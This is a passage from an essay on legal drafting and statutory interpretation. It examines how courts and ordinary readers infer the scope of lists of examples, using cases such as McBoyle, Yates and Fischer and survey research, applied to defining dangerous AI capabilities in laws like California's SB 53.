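| The listed items, which do not limit the class | Yes, if it poses a serious risk |

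The natural reading of "but not limited to" rules out only the first meaning, but the hard cases depend on the choice between the last two. In *Say Hi to “Ambiguity of the Specific Versus the General”*, Adams proposes treating this as a distinct kind of ambiguity, which supports the second-puzzle hypothesis.

"Such as" introduces examples in ordinary English, so a court is unlikely to treat the open list as complete. Parchomovsky and Stein would treat that list as a catalog and choose the fourth meaning above.

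All four versions of the invented clause begin with "means", which is compatible with "such as". In the open list, "means" limits the definition to the general standard, so a capability that poses no serious risk can't qualify, and "such as" leaves the list of examples open within that standard. The two would conflict only if a drafter joined them in a single phrase. The Commonwealth's *Definitions and Interpretation Provisions*, part of a manual for legislative drafters, calls "means and includes" confusing, if not meaningless. It also warns against "means, but is not limited to", which turns a definition into a set of mere examples and nearly cancels it.

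### Lists with no connecting words

Some lists do not indicate whether they are complete. Courts may then turn to *expressio unius*, the canon that naming some items excludes the rest. The Congressional Research Service describes canons as presumptions about how courts ordinarily read statutes, and other evidence can outweigh them. SB 53's list of causes of harm is close to this kind, because it follows the words "any of the following" and has no catch-all clause. A court would probably treat that list as complete, especially if it noticed that Senator Wiener's previous bill had a catch-all clause.

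Tobia, Slocum and Nourse show in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* that the canon can't apply to every list, using two remarks from a mother to her daughter Sally. If the mother says "You may have a cookie and a scoop of ice cream," Sally may not have a candy bar. But if she tells Sally not to "hit, kick, or bite" her brother, it doesn't follow that Sally may pinch him. So naming some things must exclude others only under some further condition, which, according to Tobia and colleagues, neither courts nor scholars have identified. In *Reading Law*, Garner and Justice Antonin Scalia simply advise judges to apply the canon with "great caution" and "common sense". Tobia and colleagues object that this is close to a tautology, since a judge already convinced that a list is complete will find it complete.

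This may be because the first remark gives permission and the second forbids something. Sally needs permission to eat sweets, so anything her mother leaves out stays forbidden. But she knows she shouldn't hurt her brother even without a full list of ways to hurt him. How easily the speaker could have finished the list also matters. Sally's mother can name every dessert she is willing to allow, but not every way to hurt someone.

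A list of AI hazards looks more like the ban on hitting in both respects. Biological weapons and attacks on power grids are on the list because they hurt people, and nobody can finish the list, because new models may have abilities that the drafters did not foresee. It would be odd to read such a list as permission to release a model that does something worse. But Sally already knows that pinching is wrong, for the same reason that biting is. The developer of the self-copying model has a duty to notify regulators only because a legislature created one, so it can reasonably ask where the legislature required notice of self-copying.

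The wording of the duty can also change the comparison. "Do not release a model that can help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid" resembles the ban on hitting. "Test every model for help with biological weapons and attacks on power grids" sounds more like a shopping list, which people usually treat as a complete set of instructions.

Courts still have good reason to read a testing duty more broadly than a penalty. Making a developer run an unnecessary evaluation is less serious than punishing a company for breaking a rule it could not have found in the text. American courts have traditionally resolved serious doubts about the meaning of criminal laws in the defendant's favour for much the same reason.

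However, a legislature often defines a term once and uses it for both the duty and the penalty, and a judge would need a good reason to give one definition two meanings. A duty to test with no penalty may also achieve little. A drafter who wants to treat the duty and the penalty differently can write two definitions, with an open list of dangers that developers must test for and a closed list of failures that the state can punish.

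### The drafters' dispute

Drafters who know how courts treat lists disagree about whether to write them. *Larry Potter and the Deathly Canon* (Cooney, 2020), a comic court scene about a concealed sorcerer's staff, bases its argument on a real Michigan case, *People v Smith* (1975). State law made it a crime to carry a concealed dagger, dirk, stiletto, double-edged stabbing instrument "or any other dangerous weapon". The state's Supreme Court agreed that a military rifle was a dangerous weapon in the general sense, but held that this law did not cover it because every listed item was a stabbing weapon. The court relied on *ejusdem generis*, the canon that limits general words beside a list to things of the same kind.

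In *What Does It Mean to Be a “Truly Knowledgeable Drafter”?*, Adams quotes a passage that blames drafters for results like this. It suggests that a lawyer "may be guilty of malpractice" for adding a general term to two or more specific ones without intending to limit the general term.

Cooney's fictional judge wonders whether a carefully drafted general term with no list would work better. "Dangerous weapon" alone would have covered the rifle with little argument. But people disagree much more about what counts as a serious risk to public safety than about whether a rifle is dangerous. If an AI law drops its examples, nobody has to work out what the examples have in common, but the standard stays just as vague.

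The judge also suggests putting the general term first and following it with a short example introduced by "including". He expects this wording to remain fuzzy in hard cases but perhaps be less fuzzy in typical ones. Executive Order 14110 followed this pattern. A judge who reads "any dangerous weapon" before the daggers may be less inclined to read the law as covering only blades. However, Tobia and colleagues define *ejusdem generis* to cover general words before or after a list, and many American courts have limited general words that come first. A reader commenting on Adams's post about knowledgeable drafters applies the canon to "pets, including [without limitation] cats and dogs" and concludes that the phrase covers only pets of the same kind as cats and dogs.

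Other drafters keep the list and add a disclaimer that it sets no limit, as Garner does in his definition of "including". Garner challenged anyone to find a case where a court had treated "including", defined this way, as introducing an exhaustive list. If a judge is determined to ignore the definition, he wrote, "there's no help for it." Adams thinks Garner gives up too easily. He wants drafters to choose their general words carefully enough to need no disclaimer. That is good advice when a suitable general word exists, as "taxation" did for the land bank. AI drafters have not found one yet, which is largely why they add examples.

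A stronger disclaimer could address the class as well as the list: "These examples do not limit the meaning of 'serious risk to public safety'." A court could hardly reach the Michigan court's result under that sentence. But examples that don't affect how a court reads the standard don't make it any clearer. The anchoring hypothesis depends on readers learning from the examples, and they can learn less as the drafter disclaims the examples more completely.

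### Back to the four versions

The connecting words settle the case of the self-copying model by themselves only when the list is closed. A comparison with Sally's brother is then unlikely to change a court's mind. The bare standard has no list, so it has no such words to interpret.

Under the open list, the regulator could use "such as" to argue that the law covers self-copying, but the two sides would still dispute whether a covered capability needs a malicious user. The catch-all version is also clearly open, because it covers "other harm of comparable severity". The developer could cite the Michigan rifle case and argue that "other harm" means harm from weapons. The regulator could answer that the Michigan law did not specify how an unlisted weapon had to resemble the listed ones, whereas this clause specifies severity. The regulator has the better argument, though SB 1047's defenders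 read a similar clause more like the developer does.

A narrower disclaimer would work better in the open list than "but not limited to". The drafters could add: "The examples show how severe a harm must be, and do not limit the kinds of capability this definition covers." The developer could then no longer rely on the absence of a malicious user, but would still have to estimate how much harm the copies could do.

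## How courts infer a class from examples

Once a court has decided that a list is open, it must work out what kind of thing the examples illustrate. American judges usually rely on two canons. One is *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), which kept the rifle out of Michigan's law on concealed weapons. The other is *noscitur a sociis* ("it is known by its associates"), under which judges read a word in light of the words around it. This canon needs no catch-all clause, so a judge can also use it to narrow an item in a closed list. *The Association Game* (Ziemnick, 2025) illustrates it with the word "bud", which means a friend beside "mate" and "pal" but a beer beside "Stella".

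Both canons reflect how people normally write lists. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman surveyed 137 lawyers who worked for members of Congress. Ziemnick reports that most did not know the canons' Latin names, but only two thought that the items in a statutory list rarely or never relate to one another. When judges disagree about a list, they usually disagree about how its items are related.

### The steps of the inference

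In a 2022 dispute over layoffs, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether COVID-19 was a natural disaster under the WARN Act. That federal law requires employers to give notice of certain layoffs, unless the cause is "any form of natural disaster, such as a flood, earthquake, or the drought" then affecting American farmland. The clause has the same form as the open list in the invented notification law.

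The court looked for a feature common to floods, earthquakes and droughts. It settled on "hydrological, geological, and meteorological events", which left out a pandemic. Ziemnick points out that all three examples can also kill people, affect large areas and make places uninhabitable. A pandemic kills people over a large area too, and the court did not explain why it chose its own feature over these others.

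A judge also has to choose how general the feature should be. Ziemnick gives the example of "Stephen Curry, LeBron James, Kevin Durant, and other athletes". The other athletes might be basketball players, professionals in any sport, or men. The judge can't simply pick the narrowest feature that fits, because a reader could limit the class to players who started in both the 2014 and 2019 All-Star games, and "other athletes" would then mean exactly three people. In *Reading Law*, Justice Scalia and Bryan Garner recommend the "most general quality" that is relevant to the context. But features are hard to rank by generality, so the choice depends mostly on what the judge considers relevant to the context.

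The judge next checks the proposed class against the law's purpose and the rest of its text. If the WARN Act excuses employers because nobody can give notice of an earthquake, a pandemic seems to qualify as well. But a drought builds up over months, so this purpose does not explain all the examples either. The judge can test the unlisted case only after settling such points, and by then the answer is usually obvious. For example, COVID-19 clearly qualifies if the class is events that kill people, but not if it is geological events.

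### An airplane and a fish

The government alleged that William McBoyle hired a pilot in 1926 to steal an airplane and fly it from Illinois to Oklahoma, according to Wisotsky's *How to interpret statutes*. A federal law of 1919 made it a crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines. It defined the term to include automobiles, automobile trucks, automobile wagons, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle argued that a vehicle had to travel on the ground. The appeals court rejected this argument and upheld his conviction, with one judge dissenting, according to a law journal's *Comment on Recent Decisions*.

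In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes took the class to be vehicles that run on land, whereas the appeals court had taken it to be self-propelled vehicles in general.

The examples fit both the narrower class of land vehicles and the wider class that includes aircraft. The exclusion of vehicles that run on rails can also support either reading. A drafter who excluded trains was probably thinking about things on the ground, but could have excluded airplanes too. The law's evident purpose, to stop thieves escaping with vehicles across state lines, favours the wider class, since an airplane is better for escaping than a car. Holmes relied instead on the everyday meaning of "vehicle" and on the principle that people deserve fair warning of what is a crime. In *United States v. Peoples* (1943), the U.S. District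 Court for the Northern District of California quoted him in support of reading criminal laws strictly when it discussed whether "vessel" covers aircraft. If the same definition had appeared in a law about registering vehicles, the fair-warning argument for the narrower class would have been weaker.

*Yates v. United States* (2015) concerned a boat captain whose undersized red grouper went into the sea after an officer had inspected the catch. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying a "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion, which SCOTUSblog reports had the support of four justices, limited "tangible object" to objects "used to record or preserve information", even though a fish is a tangible object in the ordinary sense. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote for the captain but wrote separately.

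Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, found a different common feature in the list. Records, documents and objects can all provide information and so serve as evidence. A fish too short to catch legally is good evidence, so it belongs in her class. The captain won 5 to 4, but neither class had majority support.

Ginsburg described records and documents as things that preserve information, and Kagan described them as things that can be evidence. Both descriptions are accurate, because a record can be evidence by virtue of the information it preserves. The two examples alone could not settle which description mattered. Alito looked at the surrounding text instead. According to *Statutory Interpretation*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, he noted that verbs such as "falsifies" suit files better than fish and that the provision's title mentions records. He accepted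 that "perhaps none of these features by itself" would have been enough.

*Yates* supports the hypothesis that a list of examples gives readers a second puzzle, which is to work out what the examples have in common. The nine justices could not agree on what "record" and "document" had in common. But Supreme Court cases are a biased sample, because lists that work give people little reason to litigate for years and so rarely reach the Court.

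### When courts refuse to look for a class

A judge can also decide that the examples have no useful common feature and read the general words literally. In *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), a prisoner sued the government over belongings that went missing during a transfer. The law allowed many such claims, but not over goods detained by "any officer of customs or excise or any other law enforcement officer". Ali argued that the class was officers who enforce customs and excise laws, and so excluded prison officers.

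Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a majority of five, refused to apply the canon. He found it "not apparent what common attribute connects" officers of customs and officers of excise. Ali had proposed one, but Thomas thought others, such as collecting taxes, were just as plausible. The Court therefore gave the general words their full breadth, and Ali lost. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting with three colleagues, would have limited the class to officers doing customs or excise work, which was close to what Ali had proposed.

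In *Ali*, Thomas treated the existence of several possible common features as a reason not to narrow the general words, while in *Yates* five justices narrowed them anyway. A regulator defending a broad reading of an AI law would cite *Ali* and argue that biological weapons and cyberattacks have too many things in common for any one of them to limit the law. If the regulator won, readers would no longer have to solve the second puzzle, but they would have to interpret "serious risk to public safety" without help from the examples.

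It is also unclear how many examples a class requires. In *Graham County v. Wilson* (2010), the Court had to interpret "administrative" in a list of "congressional, administrative, or Government Accounting Office" reports and other inquiries. An appeals court had taken it to mean federal administrative reports, because Congress and the accounting office are both federal. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, thought the three items "too few and too disparate" to limit one another. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, saying they were obviously all federal. Ziemnick finds the majority's position strange and notes that courts have used the canon on lists of three in other cases, including *Yates*. Most AI lists have three or four items, so a drafter can't predict whether a court will think them long enough.

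In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the justices disagreed about whether the statute contained a list at all. The first of its two numbered clauses punishes anyone who corruptly "alters, destroys, mutilates, or conceals a record, document, or other object" to keep it from being used properly in an official proceeding. The second punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding". The government had charged a participant in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol under the second clause.

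Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of six, treated that clause as the end of a list. He imagined a zoo sign telling visitors not to "pet, feed, yell or throw objects at the animals, or otherwise disturb them". He argued that a visitor who disturbs an animal by eating in front of it has not broken the rule, although the words literally cover this. He also relied on *Begay v. United States*, in which the Court had read "otherwise" as a limit. The majority concluded that the clause covers only interference with records, documents, objects or "other things" used in the proceeding.

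Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Kagan and Sotomayor, answered that the zoo sign has a list and a catch-all, while the statute has two separate prohibitions. On her reading, the second clause covers obstruction of an official proceeding by any means not listed in the first. She also complained that the majority never decided whether the examples share a connection to physical evidence or to evidence of any kind, including testimony. Ziemnick agrees that the majority should have explained this. The difference will matter to someone who persuades a witness to lie without touching a document.

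SB 1047 also put its catch-all in a separate numbered item, so an agency could have used Barrett's argument to claim that the item stood alone. The argument would have been weak, because the item covered only harms comparable in severity to those in the other three items and could not be read without them.

### Whether the order of the words matters

The general words followed the examples in *McBoyle*, but they come first in the WARN Act and Executive Order 14110. Some courts apply *ejusdem generis* only when the general words come last, and commentators disagree about whether this is right. Gregory Englert defends applying the canon in either order and thinks most courts do so. Wexler (2020) notes in *Fun with Reverse Ejusdem Generis* that Scalia and Garner reject both claims.

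The order of the examples and the general words may well affect meaning, as it might have in the Michigan weapons law. After a list of blades, the word "other" suggests more weapons of the same kind. When the general words come first, the examples may be there only to make clear that items such as daggers are covered.

California's Supreme Court, however, held in *People v. Arias* (2008) that the canon applies whether the general words come before or after the list. The case concerned a law against hiding drugs in a vehicle's "false compartment". The law defined this as any space intended or designed for concealing drugs, "including, but not limited to" altered fuel tanks and other modified parts. The court used the list to limit the definition to spaces that somebody had modified.

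*Arias* would matter if California made its list of AI dangers non-exhaustive. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk now covers only the listed items, so it has no general words for *ejusdem generis* to limit. Suppose the legislature replaced it with "any capability that poses a catastrophic risk, including, but not limited to," the present items. A developer could cite *Arias* to argue that an unlisted capability must resemble those items in kind as well as in severity, even though the general standard comes before the list.

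Even where courts insist on the traditional order for *ejusdem generis*, a drafter gains little certainty by putting the general words first. The WARN Act does this, and the Fifth Circuit narrowed its general words by citing *noscitur a sociis* instead.

### When the general words limit the examples

The catch-all clause can also narrow the listed items, an inference Wexler discusses as a "reverse" canon. A law about "iguanas, tortoises, rattlesnakes, and other land reptiles" probably doesn't cover the marine iguanas of the Galápagos, because the word "other" implies that the listed animals are land reptiles too. Judges have argued about such clauses since at least 1818, but the canon had no name until a federal judge gave it one in 1996.

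In 1914, a Californian court considered a local ban on the sale of alcoholic liquors, defined in the law as "spirituous, vinous and malt liquors" and any other liquor with at least one percent alcohol. A man in Arbuckle had sold a malt drink with less than one percent alcohol. The court held that the one percent minimum applied to the listed drinks too, so he had not broken the law. Two years later, Washington's Supreme Court called this reasoning "obviously unsound". It thought that general words after a list were meant only to add to it.

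The Washington court had a point, because a legislature has no need to name examples if the catch-all already determines everything the law covers. Chief Justice John Marshall used this argument in 1818 to uphold the death penalty for robbery at sea, even though robbery on land did not carry it. The law covered murder, robbery and any "other offence" that was punishable by death on land. But, as the dissenting judge objected, Marshall's reading gave the word "other" no effect.

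Wexler suggests several ways to choose between the two readings. The most important is to ask how precise the catch-all is. A precise catch-all probably expresses a limit the drafters wanted, while a vague one may only be their best attempt to describe the items they had just listed.

He applies this to *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases. The Clean Air Act defines an air pollutant as "any air pollution agent or combination of such agents", including any physical or chemical substance that enters the air. Stevens, writing for the majority, thought this covered "all airborne compounds of whatever stripe". Scalia dissented, arguing that a substance also had to be an "air pollution agent" and that the agency could reasonably conclude carbon dioxide was not one. He borrowed an example from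 the government's brief, in which the phrase "any American automobile, including any truck or minivan" does not cover a foreign minivan.

Wexler thinks the majority should have answered this argument, which neither Scalia nor the government had identified as a known canon. But he thinks the minivan was a poor comparison, because everyone knows what an American automobile is, while "air pollution agent" is so vague that it may not exclude anything. He does not claim the majority reached the wrong result.

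The reverse canon qualifies the drafters' convention that items named after "includes" are always covered. It also makes the executive order harder to interpret than it first appears. The order's third example, evasion of human control, covers trivial deceptions unless the words "serious risk" limit it. Limiting the example in this way applies the reverse canon, but the reading is fairly weak under Wexler's test because "serious risk" is about as imprecise as "air pollution agent".

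A precise catch-all can also be read to narrow the examples before it. Suppose the invented clause covered the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, to attack a power grid, "or to cause any other event that kills more than 100 people". A developer whose model could help someone make a weapon that might kill ten people could argue that the law did not cover the model. If a court agreed, the number would have weakened the drafters' leading example, even though they may have added it only to clarify what else the law covers.

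### Whether judges can choose the class they want

If several features fit the same examples, judges might choose the one that leads to the result they already prefer. Anita Krishnakumar, one of the critics Ziemnick responds to, argues that finding a common theme involves "a fair amount of guesswork" about what Congress was trying to do. She calls the result a "discretionary free-for-all". William Eskridge, Brian Slocum and Kevin Tobia ask how a judge in *Yates* could have chosen neutrally between objects that store information and objects that serve as evidence.

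The votes don't suggest simple partisanship. In *Yates*, Scalia and Thomas joined Kagan's dissent, while Roberts joined Ginsburg. In *Fischer*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson voted with Roberts, and Barrett dissented with two liberal colleagues. The justices may still have been influenced by concern about harsh punishment. The Court chose a narrow class in *McBoyle*, *Yates* and *Fischer*, where someone faced prison, and no class in *Ali*, where the dispute was over lost property. But four cases are weak evidence, and the Fifth Circuit narrowed the WARN Act's exception when nobody faced prison.

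A developer has reason to worry even if every judge is impartial, because impartial judges who choose different features are as hard to predict as biased ones. The decision may also give later readers little guidance. A Minnesota court interpreted a law that let people carry a pistol in a car if it was in a "closed and fastened case, gunbox, or securely tied package". It ruled that a purse was not a "case" but, according to Ziemnick, never fully explained what would be. Parchomovsky and Stein expect catalogs to become clearer as courts add decided cases to them, but a ruling like this one only excludes a single item.

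Ziemnick proposes that judges explain their reasoning step by step. They should first establish that the words are associated and have at least one feature in common. They should then define the listed words, set out the competing features that would change the result, and use the context to choose between them. If the context does not support any one feature, the judge should decide the case on other grounds and need not cite the canon. He offers *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) as a model. In that case, a unanimous Court worked through the definitions of "cause", "suit", "proceeding" and "controversy" before deciding that they all involved a formal exercise of government power.

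He explains the role of context with a letter from an angry neighbour. The letter says that the neighbour wants to keep his garden safe and will call animal control if your cat harms any more "orchids, lilies, hydrangeas, or other plants". All three examples are flowers, but the threat also covers his aloe vera, because the stated purpose shows that the class is plants in his garden. Grass in your own yard is outside the class, even though it is a plant.

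The proposal answers part of the objection. A judge who has to write down the rival feature can't pretend there was only one, and lower courts can apply a class more easily once somebody has named it. But the proposal doesn't give judges a neutral way to choose between the features. Ziemnick leaves open what counts as "context" beyond the full text of the statute, and judges often disagree about that. The justices in *Yates* had already written down both features, and they disagreed about the context.

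Inferring a class from examples works best when the law states a specific purpose. "To protect public safety" helps little, since almost any dangerous capability threatens public safety in some way. A purpose clause would help more if it specified whether the legislature was worried about malicious users, runaway systems or both.

### Three items and three classes

Suppose a law covers "biological weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of a developer's control, and other dangerous capabilities". At least three classes fit all the named examples, and the table tests each class on three capabilities that the law does not name. Misuse is not one of these classes, because a model might evade control without anyone asking it to. Nor is help that once required an expert, one of the features that California's Assembly committee saw in SB 53's list.

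| Possible class | Planning a deadly truck bomb from unrestricted materials | Writing false election stories that people keep sharing | Imitating voices to pass banks' identity checks and steal small sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities that could kill many people or do enormous damage | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Capabilities that can start something nobody is able to stop | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
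| Capabilities that defeat safeguards against harm | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

None of the classes fits perfectly. Evading control does not kill anyone by itself, so it belongs with mass-casualty dangers only because of what the model might do next. Some diseases and computer viruses spread out of control, but anthrax doesn't pass easily between people, and many cyberattacks stop at one target. Cyberattacks and evasion both defeat safeguards, but help with a biological weapon does so in a looser sense, by helping someone overcome the restrictions on dangerous materials and the shortage of people who know how to use them.

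A judge would probably choose the class defined by severity, especially if the law mentioned public safety. The voice-imitation case seems too minor to belong beside biological weapons. But if the law's title referred to loss of control, the class of unstoppable harms would be at least as plausible. If the provision were grouped with the state's computer crimes, a prosecutor could reasonably argue for the class about safeguards.

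The drafters could prevent the dispute by naming the feature, for example with "and other capabilities that could kill more than 100 people". Under the reverse canon, a developer might then claim that the 100-death threshold also applies to cyberattacks, which would exempt a model able to shut down one small hospital. To avoid this, the drafters could put the threshold in a separate sentence and state whether it applies to the named items.

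## How ordinary readers generalise from examples

American judges often defend the canons as summaries of how ordinary people use language. If the judges are right, people who have never heard of *ejusdem generis* should still narrow the general words beside a list, and usually to the same class. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by asking thousands of Americans, most without legal training, what short pieces of legal text mean.

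### Gin, rabbits and motor vehicles

Tobia and colleagues recruited 4,500 people through an online survey platform and analysed the answers of the 4,430 who passed their checks. They tested fourteen canons in three settings. Some participants read each piece of wording as part of a law, some as part of a company's rule, and the rest as an abstract rule with made-up words such as "pinol" and "rabax". The researchers could not test *ejusdem generis* or *noscitur a sociis* in the abstract setting, because participants could not tell what the made-up items had in common.

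The researchers divide a canon into the wording that triggers it, how a reader then applies it, and the other evidence that can cancel it. They tested only the triggers, so they deliberately gave participants little context. No participant read a whole statute or decided a case like McBoyle's.

For *ejusdem generis*, participants read that a law refers to "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages". They decided whether "other beverages" meant only alcoholic drinks or all drinks, including orange juice. The table gives the share of people who chose the reading that fits the canon on this question and four others.

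| Wording | Reading that fits the canon | Law | Company rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages" | Only alcoholic drinks | 70% | 62% |
| "records, documents, or tangible objects" | Only objects similar to records or documents | 62% | 63% |
| The same words after "erasing writing from" | Only objects similar to records or documents | 78% | 83% |
| "a bank; a financial institution; or a savings and loan association" | The bank is a financial one, not a riverbank | 88% | 77% |
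| "No one may enter restaurants with dogs or cats" | The rule does not keep out a pet rabbit | 52% | 36% |

In the first four rows, most readers let the surrounding words narrow the meaning, but some of the majorities are modest. If 70 percent of people exclude orange juice, two readers picked at random will agree about it 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they each tossed a coin.

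Each percentage is also based on fewer people than the total suggests. Participants in the legal and company settings answered 22 questions, but the main analysis used only each person's first answer, so that one question could not influence the next. That left about 67 people per question in the legal setting. Because they were making 60 comparisons, Tobia and colleagues set a strict threshold for statistical significance of p < 0.00083, which means that chance alone would produce a result that lopsided less than once in a thousand tries. The gin result in the legal setting missed this threshold (p = 0.0039), though in their summary they still count *ejusdem generis* among the canons people apply. The results for "bank" and "erasing writing from" easily met the threshold.

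The wording about records comes from the law in *Yates*, a case about undersized fish, and one of the answer choices mentioned a fish. Adding three words about erasing writing raised support for the narrow reading from 62 to 78 percent in the legal setting. This fits the approach of Justice Alito, who relied partly on the verbs around the list. But the narrow answer covered objects "similar to records or documents" without specifying the kind of similarity, which Ginsburg and Kagan disagreed about.

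The gin question has the same gap. Gin, bourbon, vodka and rum are all spirits, so a reader could limit the class to spirits and leave out beer, but neither answer allowed for this. The result shows that most people narrow "other beverages", but not that they agree on a class.

There was also no group that read "beverages" without the list. Almost everyone would presumably count orange juice as a beverage, so the four examples may have reduced near-unanimous agreement to a 70–30 split. Examples could still help with a phrase like "serious risk to public safety", because people probably disagree about what it means without them. But adding examples to a general word that is already clear may reduce agreement about what it covers.

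The results for closed lists are harder to explain. Of the people who read the ban on dogs and cats as a restaurant chain's rule, 64 percent thought it also kept out other things, such as a rabbit, which is the opposite of what *expressio unius* predicts. Another question defined "motor vehicle" as a term that "shall include" automobiles, automobile trucks, automobile wagons and motorcycles. Drafters use "include" to keep a list open, but people in the legal setting leaned towards treating those four items as the whole list. Neither result met the strict threshold.

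If both results hold, readers went beyond the listed items when the list looked closed, but kept to them when drafters would have called the list open. The type of rule may explain this. A ban on dogs in restaurants has an obvious purpose that also applies to rabbits, just as the ban on biting Sally's brother has a purpose that applies to pinching. The definition of "motor vehicle" gave readers no purpose to work from, so they may have kept to the listed items. A hazard definition looks more like the "motor vehicle" definition, at least to someone who reads it without the rest of the law. An engineer who reads that "dangerous capability" *includes* two items may well assume that it covers only those two, despite the convention in drafting manuals. Tobia and colleagues did not test "such as", which is probably more likely to make readers treat a list as open.

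Tobia and colleagues repeated the legal questions with 122 law students at two law schools, who had not yet studied the canons in a legislation course. The students followed most canons, including *ejusdem generis*, more often than the general public did. They were divided over whether "include" introduces a complete list. The researchers write that the students accepted *expressio unius*, although their summary table marks that result as unclear. The general public was also less confident about *expressio unius* than about most other questions.

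### Telling readers about a canon

In *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, Chen (2025) calls a canon valid if competent speakers accept the inference it describes, and efficacious if mentioning it changes how they read a text. A valid canon can still be useless in an argument if hearing it never changes anyone's mind.

Chen tested efficacy on about 1,500 American adults with four scenarios, one for each canon. Some participants read the disputed words in a law and others read them in an everyday document. Within each group, some got no guidance, some got an instruction to give the words their "ordinary, everyday meaning", and some got that instruction plus an explanation of a canon. The explanations used no Latin and included a warning that the canon does not always apply. The explanation of *ejusdem generis* used the example of a customer who orders "a coke, a lemon tea, or some other beverage"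 and does not expect alcohol.

The *ejusdem generis* scenario concerned a higher tax on "trays, glasses, dishes, or other tableware", and respondents judged whether it applied to paper napkins. The everyday version was a company's notice of a price increase. The *expressio unius* scenario concerned a law requiring animal feed labels to state the ingredients, and respondents judged whether a label also had to give the percentage of each one. In the everyday version, a manufacturer gave the same instruction to a graphic designer. The table shows the share who answered yes.

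| Question | No guidance | Ordinary-meaning instruction | Canon explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tax cover paper napkins? | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| Does the price increase cover paper napkins? | 54% | 50% | 51% |
| Does the law require percentages on the label? | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Must the designer's label give percentages? | 55% | 59% | 44% |

Explaining *ejusdem generis* had one statistically significant effect. In the tax scenario, people who had read the explanation were 12.1 percentage points more likely to include napkins than people who had only the ordinary-meaning instruction (p = 0.005). They were 3.5 points more likely than people with no guidance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explaining the canon made no significant difference to how people read the price notice.

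The direction of the effect is odd because *ejusdem generis* usually narrows general words, but here more people read them broadly. Chen points out that trays, glasses and dishes are reusable and paper napkins are not, so the canon arguably should have excluded napkins. But all four are also used at meals. The explanation didn't specify which likeness to look for, so some people may have chosen one that included napkins. This is some evidence for the second-puzzle hypothesis, though Chen's data do not show why people changed their answers.

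Explaining *expressio unius* shifted answers in the expected direction. In the feed law, it reduced the share who thought percentages were compulsory by 9.1 points compared with no guidance (p = 0.034), but the difference from the ordinary-meaning group was not significant. In the graphic designer case, it reduced the corresponding share by 11.6 points compared with no guidance (p = 0.009) and by 15.1 points compared with the ordinary-meaning instruction (p = 0.001).

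The other two canons had no detectable effect. For *noscitur a sociis*, Chen used the Minnesota law on carrying a pistol in a car and asked whether a small backpack was one of the containers it allowed. The canon shifted answers by less than four points in every comparison. The fourth canon, the last-antecedent rule, applies a phrase at the end of a list only to the last item. Chen tested it with a provision that imposes a harsher sentence on people previously convicted of "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor", asking whether it also covered people convicted of sexually abusing an adult. No shift exceeded about four points.

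Four of Chen's sixteen such comparisons of people's own readings were significant at the usual level of 0.05. Only the 15.1-point effect would have remained significant if he had divided that level by sixteen, as the strictest common correction requires. He also warns that one scenario per canon cannot show which canons work in general. In the feed law, asking for the "ordinary, everyday meaning" lowered the share who read the law as requiring percentages from 65 to 52 percent, a bigger change than explaining a canon produced in most cases. A court that asks for the ordinary meaning may therefore influence the answer it gets.

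Chen suggests that people should use a canon to notice a reading they might have missed, then look for other evidence. He illustrates this with *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Echazabal* (2002). Federal disability law let employers reject applicants who would endanger other people at work. An appeals court inferred that employers could not reject someone for endangering only himself. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because people did not mention the two kinds of threat together often enough for leaving one out to be like "ignoring a twin".

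The twin test could matter to the invented notification law, whose examples are a biological weapon and an attack on a power grid. In 2023 there was no established habit of listing loss of control beside weapons and cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 have since named all three, so a developer could argue that a legislature that now names only two left out the third on purpose. The words "such as" would be a good answer to this argument, but the argument would be stronger than in 2023.

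### Lawyers, judges and drafters

The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued in 1950 that judges can find two opposing canons on almost every point. If ordinary readers were just as divided when canons conflict, a legislature could hardly expect its examples to settle much. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) tested whether they were, using 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and preferred one canon to another. He asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers how they read the disputed words.

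In a typical case, about three-quarters of participants favoured the same reading, and the court had chosen that reading in about four cases out of five. Lawyers with a financial incentive to predict the majority's answer did so at a similar rate. According to Chen, lawyers and laypeople tend to agree about ordinary meaning even when canons support opposite results.

This is encouraging for anyone who has to write a hazard definition, but three-quarters is low agreement for a law with penalties. If readers split exactly three to one, a developer that asked four of them separately would get a unanimous answer about a third of the time. Even if the developer knew the majority's view, the court would disagree with that view in about one case in five. The 180 disputes may also have been easier than average, because the judge in each one thought the text had a plain meaning. By the time Martínez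 put the cases to his participants, litigation had already made the rival readings clear, whereas the first developer to apply a new list has to work them out for itself.

Martínez gave the same disputes to leading AI models, which predicted the majority reading about as well as the judges had. A legislature could check a draft cheaply this way, as long as it allowed for the model being wrong about as often as the judges were.

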